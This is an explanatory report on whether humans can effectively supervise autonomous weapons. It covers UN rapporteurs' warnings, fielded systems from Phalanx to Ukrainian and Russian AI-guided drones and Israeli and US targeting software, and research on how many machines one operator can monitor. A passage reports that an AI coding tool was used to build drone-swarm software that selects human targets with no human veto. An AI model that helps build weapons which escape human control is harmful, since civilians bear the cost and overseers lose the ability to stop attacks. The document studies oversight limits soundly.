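# Human supervision of autonomous weapons that exceed human capacity to oversee them

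## What did the UN Special Rapporteur warn of in 2010?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A human supervisor may still watch the weapon and be able to stop it, and military planners have often pointed to this supervisor when promising that people will stay in charge of lethal force. In a 2010 report to the United Nations General Assembly, the human rights lawyer Philip Alston raised the question of whether a supervisor can do this job when the weapon reacts faster than a person or when there are many weapons to watch. The question has been on the UN's agenda since then. In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world is "dangerously close" to machines that target people and called for international regulation, as Nina Larson (2026) reported in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*.

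Alston was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, or unlawful killings in ordinary language. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert who advises the UN on one human right or issue. According to *Alston and Heyns on Unlawful Killings* (Alston, Heyns and colleagues, 2020), the holder serves unpaid for three years, renewable once, visits countries, writes to governments about alleged violations, and reports to the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly. These reports do not bind states. The post on unlawful killings dates from 1982. Alston, a law professor at New York University, held it from 2004 to 2010, and Christof Heyns, a professor of human rights law at the University of Pretoria, held it from 2010 to 2016.

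The longest part of Alston's final report to the General Assembly, the *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), is about robotic weapons. The United States had fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft systems in 2000 and more than 6,000 in 2008. People steered nearly all the armed ones by remote control and decided when to fire, and according to Alston, nobody had yet used an armed robot against a target on more than a semi-automated basis. South Korea, however, was testing a gun tower on its northern border that waited for a human command but could reportedly fire on its own. Alston complained that human rights organisations treated the subject as exotic and would put off dealing with it until the weapons were in use. He wanted them to start earlier, and he saw no inherent reason why engineers could not take the law into account in their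 designs.

### In, on and out of the loop

Alston found no agreed vocabulary. Some people called a machine "autonomous" if it could reason morally, others if it merely acted without human control, as a drone does when it lands itself. The definition at the head of this section is now the common one. Heyns (2013) used it in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* and noted that it was endorsed by both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation that usually takes the opposing side. States discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. In December 2025 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (2025) provisionally agreed on similar wording: a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening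 in those tasks. A weapon still fits that description if a person has set its target parameters beforehand.

Heyns noted that none of this implies free will or anything like a mind. He also separated autonomous machines from automatic ones, such as household appliances, which work in a structured and predictable setting. An autonomous machine works in an open setting, so its actions may be hard to predict, especially in the chaos of battle and when it meets other autonomous machines. This makes supervising it harder than watching a production line.

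Military writers describe the human role in terms of a loop. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defines three versions. With a person *in* the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a person *on* the loop, the robot does both itself, supervised by an operator who can override it. With people *out of* the loop, it needs no human input. The term "on the loop" became common largely because of a 2009 US Air Force plan, cited by both Alston and Human Rights Watch, which predicted that people would increasingly move from "in" to "on" the loop.

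A weapon with a person in the loop attacks only if that person approves, while a weapon with a person on the loop attacks unless that person vetoes it. Moving the supervisor from in the loop to on the loop therefore means that the weapon will shoot, rather than hold its fire, if the supervisor is too slow, distracted or confused to respond, or is cut off by a lost radio link.

Swarms make supervision harder because one person or a few people must oversee many machines that coordinate with one another. Alston described a system then under development in which a single operator would monitor a group of armed aircraft through a wireless network connecting each aircraft to the operator and to all the others. Each aircraft would fly itself to a designated area and use its own sensors and image processing to detect threats and targets there.

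Two bodies of law apply to such weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs armed conflict and, among other things, forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human rights law protects people against arbitrary killing in both peace and war, and sets stricter limits on force outside armed conflict, such as in policing.

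### The warning in paragraph 41

In paragraph 41 of the report, Alston was concerned that developers were producing technology "beyond humans' capacity to supervise effectively and in accordance with applicable law" because of the speed of such machines. He wrote that processing intelligence quickly is useful, but that at some point the risks of a hasty decision outweigh the gain, and it is unclear where that point lies. He considered the matter pressing for weapons with a person on the loop. Earlier in the report, he had described military documents that foresaw machines answering a perceived threat with lethal force in micro- or nanoseconds, and networks of machines that would perceive and act faster than people can.

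Alston also cites research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at a time. He infers that lethal error becomes more likely as one person supervises more machines. This matters for swarms, whose main appeal is that a few people can handle many machines.

Alston concludes that mistakes that clearly violate the law will become more likely unless people take adequate precautions and build them into the systems.

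Alston hedged every step, and he had reason to. His point about speed rested on plans for weapons that did not yet exist. His point about numbers rested on people *controlling* aircraft, which is more work per machine than watching aircraft that fly and aim by themselves. Paragraph 41 also skips the difference between a "mistake" and a "violation". Heyns explained it in a 2016 report, reprinted in the compendium's chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The law expects someone who takes a targeting decision to act reasonably on the information available, and if they do, they are not legally responsible when the decision turns out wrong. So an overloaded supervisor's error breaks the law only if somebody also failed in a duty, perhaps the supervisor, or perhaps whoever gave one person more weapons than anyone could watch.

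The two parts of Alston's phrase should therefore be considered separately. Alston does not define "effectively", but it is a factual question of whether the person can see what the weapon is about to do, understand why, and stop it in time. "In accordance with applicable law" is a legal question of what the rules require of an attack and of the people who launch it. A weapon can pass either test and fail the other. Heyns suggests that a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy IHL. Its attacks could be lawful even if its supervisor were much too slow to stop them. But a supervisor with plenty of time and a perfect view can knowingly let an unlawful attack proceed.

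The tests depend on each other when the machine cannot make the legal judgement itself. Heyns gives the difficult example of a weapon that must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Alston makes the same point about cities, where even soldiers often struggle to identify lawful targets and must judge quickly as circumstances change. If people send a weapon that cannot reliably make such distinctions into a place where it must, the lawfulness of the attack may depend on a supervisor who can.

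### What Alston asked for

Alston saw potential advantages in robotic weapons. They can go where soldiers would die, and may cost less. A robot does not need to put its own survival first, so it might use lethal force more sparingly than a frightened soldier. It might also respond faster and more accurately, using information from more sources, and so harm fewer bystanders. It does not get tired or act out of revenge. It can record what it does, which might make armed forces easier to hold to account. Alston called these advantages hypothetical, because nothing guarantees that the people who design and program the weapons will realise them. Two of them also cause the problem in paragraph 41. Faster reactions might save bystanders, but they also leave the supervisor unable to keep up. A "force multiplier", the military's term for equipment that lets fewer people do more, tends to mean more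 machines for each person.

His main request was for study. He asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian officials, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers, who would advise on how to make the technology comply with the law. He named three measures for them to consider:

- any unmanned or robotic weapon should have safety standards at least as good as those of a comparable manned system;
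- there should be requirements to test the technology's reliability and performance before anyone deploys it;
- weapons should carry recording systems and other technology that let investigators establish what happened and who was answerable.

The second and third addressed complaints about practice at the time. The US military had acknowledged that, to save soldiers' lives, it fielded unmanned systems in Iraq and Afghanistan without the usual arrangements for reliability and maintenance. Some unmanned systems kept no record of their actions, so a soldier could blame the machine.

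The three measures have little to do with supervision. None limits the number of weapons one person may watch or requires that the person have a minimum time to intervene. The comparison with manned systems helps least with swarms, since forty aircraft under one operator have no obvious manned counterpart. Testing could address the problem, but only if it includes the supervisor as well as the machine, and Alston does not specify that.

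He also did not call for a ban. He described whether lethal force should ever be fully automated as a "fundamental question" that the expert group could address, alongside better definitions and more empirical research. Two years later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that fully autonomous weapons could never meet the requirements of IHL, and asked states to adopt a treaty prohibiting their development, production and use.

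### Heyns's sharper claim

Heyns returned to the subject in April 2013 with a report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics, and in paragraph 41 he extended Alston's concern. A person on the loop can in principle override the weapon, but Heyns wrote that this power may be limited in practice, because robots often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information they use. Where that is so, people are "de facto out of the loop", and the machine counts as an autonomous weapon regardless of what its makers call it.

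Alston had said that supervision might be inadequate. Heyns went further, saying that supervision can be too inadequate to count as supervision at all, so a government cannot take a weapon out of the category by giving someone a stop button. Human Rights Watch had drawn the same line five months earlier, when its definition of a fully autonomous weapon included any system with so little human oversight that people are effectively out of the loop. It also quoted Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who put the time for overriding C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, at half a second, a more realistic figure than nanoseconds.

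Speed is the weaker of Heyns's two reasons. He cites no source for the nanosecond figure, and a fast computation does not by itself make supervision impossible. A weapon might choose its target in an instant but take several minutes to reach it, and a supervisor could use those minutes to call off the attack if the weapon can still receive orders. What matters is the time between the machine's choice and the last moment at which anyone can call off the attack. That time is very short for a gun firing at a mortar round but may be longer for a slow aircraft. The hidden basis of the decision is harder to overcome, because extra time is of little use to a supervisor who cannot find out why the machine chose one vehicle and not another.

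Heyns thought that people remain in what he called the "wider loop" because they program the weapon's goals, decide when to activate it and can deactivate it if necessary. He also accepted that autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some circumstances, especially when used alongside human soldiers, but he put the burden of proof on those who wanted to use them.

Heyns repeated Alston's proposal for an expert group in a stronger form, as a high-level panel that would report within a year. He also called on each state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until there was an international framework for them. He argued for a pause because little may be known about a technology's risks before it exists, but once the weapons are available and powerful interests support them, it may be too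 late to control them. He welcomed a 2012 US Department of Defense directive as a form of moratorium that a leading potential producer had imposed on itself.

Heyns had a further objection, which would stand even if the weapons obeyed IHL perfectly. By 2016 he was asking both whether autonomous weapons can target lawfully and, as a separate question, whether they should be allowed to target human beings at all. He suggested that a killing may be arbitrary unless a person has deliberated and decided on it. If so, a supervisor matters for the sake of the enemy soldier as well as the bystander, and it is hard to see how half a second to object could amount to deliberation.

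The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, urged all countries to endorse Heyns's recommendations, listing the national moratorium first. That year the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The resulting talks were still going on in 2026. On 4 September that year, the group of governmental experts adopted by consensus the final report on its latest three years of work, according to its chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript.

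## Which weapons in use leave a supervisor little time or knowledge?

Most of the weapons that worried Alston in 2010 were still only planned. Armed forces now use several kinds that limit supervision in different ways. The crew of a naval gun may have only a few seconds to stop it from firing. Someone who launches a drone with no radio link cannot stop it after launch. An officer who approves targets proposed by a computer can reject any of them, but may not have time to check each one or be able to see the data behind it.

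The evidence is uneven, partly because much of it comes from people at war. A claim counts here as documented if the armed force concerned has acknowledged the practice, or if technical literature or undisputed physical evidence establishes it. It counts as credibly reported if journalists have spoken to several informed people or examined the evidence themselves. It counts as merely alleged if it rests on the word of one interested party, or on inference from what a weapon could do.

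### Missile and rocket defences

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US and allied warships have carried since about 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it searches the sky, tracks objects, identifies threats, fires, and checks whether it has hit. The crew chooses when to use this mode and can order the gun to hold fire. CNN reported that in January 2024 the US destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx on a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in five or six seconds. In that time the crew can see a radar track and, on newer versions, a thermal image. The gun itself cannot query an aircraft's identification transponder, so it distinguishes threats from other traffic only by how they move.

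C-RAM, the system that Singer said gives its operator half a second to override it, mounts the same gun on a trailer to protect bases. Accounts differ on whether the operator can veto firing or must confirm, before the gun fires, that the track is a projectile and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. With so little time, the difference matters mainly if the operator does not respond, because the gun would then fire under the first arrangement but not the second.

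Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, connects a long-range radar to the ship's missiles and guns. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The crew writes rules in advance about which tracks count as threats, using features such as speed, altitude and heading. The modes range from manual to Auto-Special, in which the ship fires at anything that meets the rules unless someone stops it. A separate switch blocks all firing. The crew may have several minutes to respond to a distant aircraft, but a missile skimming the waves may not appear over the horizon until it is about 25 kilometres away, leaving less than 90 seconds. The crew sees symbols, radar data and transponder replies, but rarely the object itself. Crews can also make bad decisions when they have more time, as when the crew of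 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

All of these automatic modes are documented. Tanks carry faster systems of the same kind, such as Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena, which destroy incoming rockets at close range. These defensive systems have attracted less opposition than other autonomous weapons because they mostly fire at fast objects coming straight at a ship, base or vehicle. South Korea and Israel also have stationary guns that can fire at people, and it is much easier to make a mistake about the target with these.

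### Loitering munitions and broken radio links

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles an area looking for a target and then dives into the target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, targets radars. Its crew chooses a search area, loads a description of the radar signals to look for, and launches it, after which it needs no further contact with them. According to Scharre, it can search for about two and a half hours, and it attacks when it picks up a matching signal.

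Harpy can fly for two and a half hours, which is plenty of time for a supervisor to intervene, but its crew cannot see the target or call off the attack. They do not know which radar it will find, or whether the enemy has placed that radar beside a hospital. Harpy's documented capability shows that a weapon can escape supervision without being fast.

It is harder to establish whether anyone has used a loitering munition in this way against people. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had attacked retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not show that a Kargu-2 had been in that mode during an attack, or that one had killed anybody.

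In Ukraine, jamming has driven the move to autonomy. Each side jams the radio links between enemy drones and their pilots, so pilots have looked for ways to hit a target without a signal. The main answer has been machine vision, which both sides have focused on since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group. The drone stores an image of the target and follows the target even if it moves. UNITED24 Media's *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming* names one such Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, and mentions foreign kits that do the same for small piloted drones. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Ukrainian soldier who hit a tank with such a drone says that without the extra guidance, "we simply could not hit it."

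A pilot flying one of these drones still finds the target on video and locks the drone onto it. If the link then fails, the drone finishes the attack by itself. This practice is documented. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon as usually defined, because a person chose the target. But once the link fails, the pilot cannot see what is happening or call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that these drones could not yet distinguish targets for themselves.

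Ukraine's ambassador to the EU said that Russia's Shahed long-range drones could recognise something resembling a power station while offline. Kyiv Post noted that an unnamed Ukrainian military official thought the technology was more conventional. The evidence for such claims became much stronger in 2026.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. The fullest account is a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once near it, the drone used its camera to pick an exact aim point, probably propane tanks.

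Investigators found no antennas on the drones from this and similar attacks, so nobody could have been steering them by radio. They did find small Nvidia computers with unencrypted memory. Ukrainian officials said the memory held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. Reporters saw wreckage from two such drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the module was one of its own, but did not confirm what the software did. The strike is credibly reported, but the account of the software depends on Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war, and on outside experts who found it convincing.

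Several other outlets carried the story without adding evidence. Ruberry (2026) restated it in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and the academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey relied on the Times when they discussed the strike in Asia Times.

If the forensic account is right, the machine counts as autonomous under the CCW experts' wording even though a person chose the petrol station, because that wording allows for preset target parameters. One Ukrainian drone expert nevertheless called it a "preprogrammed tool". Its operators could not see the student or stop the dive.

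Defenders of such weapons point out that a gunner cannot recall an artillery shell either, and that a shell cannot sense what it is about to hit. Kramer reports that some experts think weapons should one day be required to carry AI for this reason. The comparison is fair regarding control after launch, but a gunner knows where the shell is supposed to land, whereas the people who launched this drone left the exact target to its software.

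### Has an autonomous weapon targeted people?

The day after Ruberry's article appeared, Larson reported that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to directly target humans. In the same report, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that armed forces were already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield. These statements are compatible with each other and with the Zaporizhzhia strike. The drone in that strike killed three people, but by Kramer's account it was searching for propane tanks rather than people.

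A Ukrainian test in 2024 challenges the experts' statement more directly. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays a June 2026 New Scientist interview in which the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the test. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a mode that searched for and attacked targets. The drones sent back no video and accepted no commands. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Crews who flew piloted drones over the area afterwards concluded that the ten had hit a truck and "a couple of soldiers".

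If this is true, machines have already selected and killed people without supervision. The public evidence is one manufacturer's statement, made two years after the event, and manufacturers have a reason to advertise what their products can do. On the other hand, he was describing fully autonomous final targeting of people, which Ukraine's rules forbid. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed in August. The human rights professor Simon Adams said in Inter Press Service's *Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that July that no government had openly admitted to deploying a weapon that kills people with no person involved in the decision.

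The latest reports, from December 2026, concern Kyiv. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia struck the city on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The systems use cheap parts, such as a hobbyist's single-board computer or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre and killed at least four people, and another killed one person in a block of flats, according to Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. The reports that Russia is using AI guidance over Kyiv are credible. Neither source establishes that software chose the places where these people were killed, or that any drone was looking for people, so the experts'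 statement of August still held in early December.

In the same attacks, much depends on what a drone does when jamming disrupts it. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, told the Financial Times that the standard program keeps such a drone searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another makes it strike anywhere. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, also reports his view that jamming cannot redirect these drones. A Ukrainian officer told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that some other models turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching the jammer on and off, his unit can keep one circling until its fuel runs out. Programmers choose before launch whether a drone will turn back or strike anywhere, and in a city that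 choice may matter more to bystanders than anything a supervisor does during the flight.

### Swarms

Many drones sent at once are a swarm only if they coordinate with one another. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones, but President Zelenskyy said that each had its own pilot. According to a Ukrainian analyst's count in Kryzhanivska's newsletter, Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv over 48 hours in December 2026, but the count is no evidence that they coordinated. The ten drones in the "Terminator" test may have hunted separately.

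Combat swarms with published numbers are much smaller. Israel used what it called a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021, but did not disclose how many aircraft each operator handled. The most detailed account of regular use is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report on software by the Ukrainian company Swarmer. Ukrainian units had used the software in combat more than a hundred times, usually with three drones and at most with eight. The company had tested it with 25. A reconnaissance drone scouts the route, and the others work out among themselves which will drop its bombs and when, though a person still authorises the strike. A planner, a drone operator and a navigator ran the operation, which would otherwise have taken nine people.

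This use is credibly reported, but it is far from a single operator supervising a large number of armed aircraft. Three people share eight drones, which is fewer than three each. The team can also take its time over the decision to attack, because it makes that decision before the drones work out their order. But the team doesn't know which drone will strike at which moment, and it would have to follow several at once to notice that one had gone wrong, which becomes harder as the swarm grows.

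Some developers are already working on software that would remove the remaining human approval. According to a DroneXL (2026) headline, Anthropic said that a freelance Russian team used its coding tool, Claude Code, to build software for swarms of attack drones. The software picks targets, including people, and gives no human a veto. The reported statement is about development, not use in combat.

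### Target-recommendation software

A person must approve each attack that targeting software proposes, and other people or weapons carry it out, so the software is not an autonomous weapon. This section includes it because people can approve attacks so quickly that their approval adds little supervision.

The Israeli military has acknowledged using Habsora ("the Gospel" in English), a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the system produced 100 a day. The military's use of Habsora to speed up target production is documented, but there is no documentation of how carefully officers checked its recommendations.

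The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said the software scored almost every adult in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then allowed staff to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

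One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would have been wrong, and checking sex would have caught very few of them.

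Abraham's sources also described a gap between approval and attack. A separate program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, but the strike might follow hours later, and sometimes nobody checked whether he was still inside. An officer could therefore approve the right target and still bomb a house that held only the man's family.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. The two accounts directly contradict each other about what Lavender is. Their claims about target reviews can both be true, because tired staff in the first weeks of a war may spend only 20 seconds on an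 examination the rules require.

The 20-second figure is credibly reported but disputed. Several insiders described the same cursory routine, though they were anonymous. The figure itself comes from an officer who was describing one period and mostly junior suspects, so it does not apply to every Israeli strike.

The United States used AI in its targeting during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said in March that AI tools were helping staff sift large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. According to a credible report in the Washington Post, the Maven Smart System, a military platform built around Palantir software and using Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance.

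US forces said that they had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long each approval took, because many people worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets long before. Outsiders cannot tell whether Cooper's "final decision" involved a real check without knowing how many reviewers there were and how many hours they spent. Nick Mottern, who campaigns for a ban on armed drones, told Inter Press Service that militaries will always claim to have a human in ultimate control, even when AI identifies the target, selects the weapon and presents that person with every element of the decision. His prediction does not show what happened in Iran, but outsiders would need to know how much of this work AI did there.

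### Time, attention or information

The cases differ in what the supervisor runs short of.

| Weapon or software | What is scarce | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx and C-RAM | Time: seconds or less | Documented |
| Aegis in automatic mode | Time, and attention when many tracks appear at once | Documented |
| Harpy | Information: no view of the target and no link | Capability documented |
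| Drones that finish an attack after losing their link | Information, once the link fails | Documented |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | Information: no link from the start | Credibly reported |
| Ukrainian "Terminator" test | Information: no video and no link | Alleged |
| Ukrainian swarms of three to eight drones | Attention, increasingly so as swarms grow | Credibly reported |
| Habsora | Attention, because of the volume of targets | Use documented, quality of checks unknown |
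| Lavender | Attention and information | Credibly reported, disputed by Israel |
| US targeting software in Iran | Possibly attention | Use documented, time per target unknown |

Alston's argument about speed best fits the missile defences, which are the oldest and least disputed weapons in the table, and his argument about numbers fits the swarms and the target lists. Neither argument covers Harpy or the drone in Zaporizhzhia. Their operators needed a picture of the target and a working link, which slower or fewer weapons would not have given them. Jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to build drones that operate without either.

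## How many machines can one person supervise, and how quickly?

Alston's argument about numbers rests on one statistic, a 50 per cent fall in performance when an operator controls two aircraft. Nobody has shown where that figure comes from. Experiments support his general worry, but the number of machines one person can supervise varies with what the person must do for each machine, how long that takes, and how long the machine can safely wait.

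### The origin of the 50 per cent figure

One of the two references in Alston's footnote is Singer's essay *Robots at War* (Wilson Quarterly, 2009). It states the figure in a single sentence, without saying who measured it or how. Singer then quotes a NATO study that called the goal of one operator controlling several vehicles "currently, at best, very ambitious, and, at worst, improbable to achieve".

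The other reference is *Human-Robot Interface*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory by Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006). Alston cites it only for the benefits and drawbacks of automation, and its discussion of how many robots one person can control contains no 50 per cent figure. The review mentions a 2003 experiment in which pilots found fewer targets with two aircraft than with one. This appears to be the experiment that *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) describes in full.

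In the experiment, 36 student pilots (24 according to the abstract) flew simulated missions at the University of Illinois. Each pilot flew one mission with a single aircraft and another with two, and each aircraft had its own screen and joystick. At the end of each of a mission's ten legs, the pilot had to inspect a known target and answer a question about it, such as how many tanks stood beside a building. On the way, the pilot also had to spot a camouflaged bunker on the video and notice when any of four gauges showed a fault. A third of the pilots steered by hand and read everything off the screen. Another third steered by hand but heard their instructions and alarms. The rest had an autopilot.

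The second aircraft did most harm to the search for bunkers:

| How the pilots worked | Bunkers found with one aircraft | Bunkers found with two | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | 57% | 40% | 30% |
| Steering by hand, with spoken instructions and alarms | 45% | 28% | 38% |
| Autopilot | 92% | 79% | 14% |

None of these falls reaches 50 per cent. The closest result is on a different measure. Pilots who steered by hand without audible alarms took 52 per cent longer to notice a faulty gauge with two aircraft than with one (10.9 seconds instead of 7.2). Singer, or someone before him, may have turned this one result into an average, but that is a guess.

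The pilots steered about as accurately with two aircraft as with one, and how well they answered the questions about known targets did not change significantly. Wickens and colleagues think the pilots treated these tasks as their main mission and gave them priority. With two aircraft, the pilots did worse at searching for bunkers, whose positions they did not know. Someone supervising a weapon has to do both kinds of task, but watching for a bus that turns into the street where a drone is about to strike is more like the bunker search.

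The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect Alston describes, but not its size. Nobody fired a weapon, so it also did not measure lethal error. Two thirds of the pilots had to steer, which the supervisor of an autonomous weapon does not have to do. The autopilot group comes closest to Alston's case, and its performance fell least. Pilots with two aircraft on autopilot found more bunkers than pilots steering one by hand, but much of that advantage came from hand-steered aircraft straying off course and never passing over some of the bunkers. Pilots steering one aircraft found 76 per cent of the bunkers that came into view, so having an autopilot roughly made up for the added difficulty of a second aircraft.

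The autopilot result looks worse when misses are counted. Pilots overlooked 8 per cent of the bunkers with one aircraft and 21 per cent with two. Misses are the most important measure for a supervisor who can only veto.

Other experiments had similar results. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 people at the US Air Force Academy monitor three and then five simulated drones, and found that they did significantly worse with five. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which operators found no more targets with three robots than with only one of the more autonomous ones, and fewer operators finished in time with three. They also report an experiment by Rehfeld and others in which adding a second robot did not help single operators or pairs, and made single operators do worse in difficult scenarios. In those scenarios, pairs did more than twice as well as people working alone, whether they had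 one robot or two.

The same review covers a US Army demonstration that tried to find a realistic workload for soldiers controlling armed reconnaissance vehicles. One soldier could manage several vehicles in calm conditions but only one during an attack. An army that bases its staffing on quiet exercises may therefore have too few supervisors during an attack, when they have the most to decide.

### Fan-out

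These experiments each tested particular machines and tasks, so their results do not transfer easily to a new weapon. Engineers use a more general measure called fan-out, the number of machines one person can attend to before some are neglected. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two durations. *Neglect time* is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to understand its situation and put it right. (Olsen and Goodrich speak of interaction effort, which in most cases comes down to time.)

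Each machine takes up a fraction of the person's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of the two durations. The number of such fractions that fit into one person's working time is the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

Suppose a drone can run for 60 seconds before it needs 15 seconds of attention. The fan-out is 1 + 60/15, or five. While one drone runs, the supervisor spends 15 seconds on each of the other four and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

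Five drones is an upper limit that no real supervisor would reach, because it requires being busy every second, never turning to the wrong drone, and never having two drones need help at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, 70 per cent of each 75-second cycle is about 52 seconds, which is enough time to supervise three drones.

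Cummings and Mitchell also corrected the formula for waiting. A drone may have to wait because the supervisor is dealing with another one, since people can solve only one complex problem at a time. It may also wait because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help, which can take anything from seconds to minutes. Both kinds of waiting add to the time for which the drone performs badly, so they go under the line:

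fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)

If each drone in the example waits an average of 15 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from five to three (1 + 60/30).

Cummings and Mitchell measured the effect of waiting in a simulator where one operator supervised four highly autonomous aircraft sent to destroy air defences. The aircraft started with planned routes and targets. The operator watched their progress, changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and in some cases armed and fired the weapons. Including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by up to 67 per cent, and most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed a problem.

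In the most automated version, the operator was on the loop, with only a veto. This should have removed most of the queue, and the reduction was indeed smaller, but it was still 36 per cent. A veto saves the supervisor the work of approving routine actions, but the supervisor still has to notice the exception. (Lapses of attention and excessive trust in the machine, which make noticing harder, can affect supervisors who have few machines and plenty of time.)

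Fan-out also depends heavily on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich judge their example, a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks, by how fast it approaches its goal. By a similar standard, a drone that can fly and navigate unaided for two hours and then needs 15 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 481. But if acceptable performance includes not attacking civilians, the drone's neglect time ends as soon as it finds something to attack. A manufacturer's claim that one person can run hundreds of drones may therefore be true of flying them without showing that one person can supervise their attacks.

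How soon a robot needs help also depends on its surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich's robot needs it sooner where obstacles are denser, and a drone looking for vehicles would presumably need more frequent checks in a city than over open desert. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, though it may also make the robot worse at its job. A weapon could similarly circle until someone has looked at the target, but this uses fuel and may expose the weapon to enemy fire.

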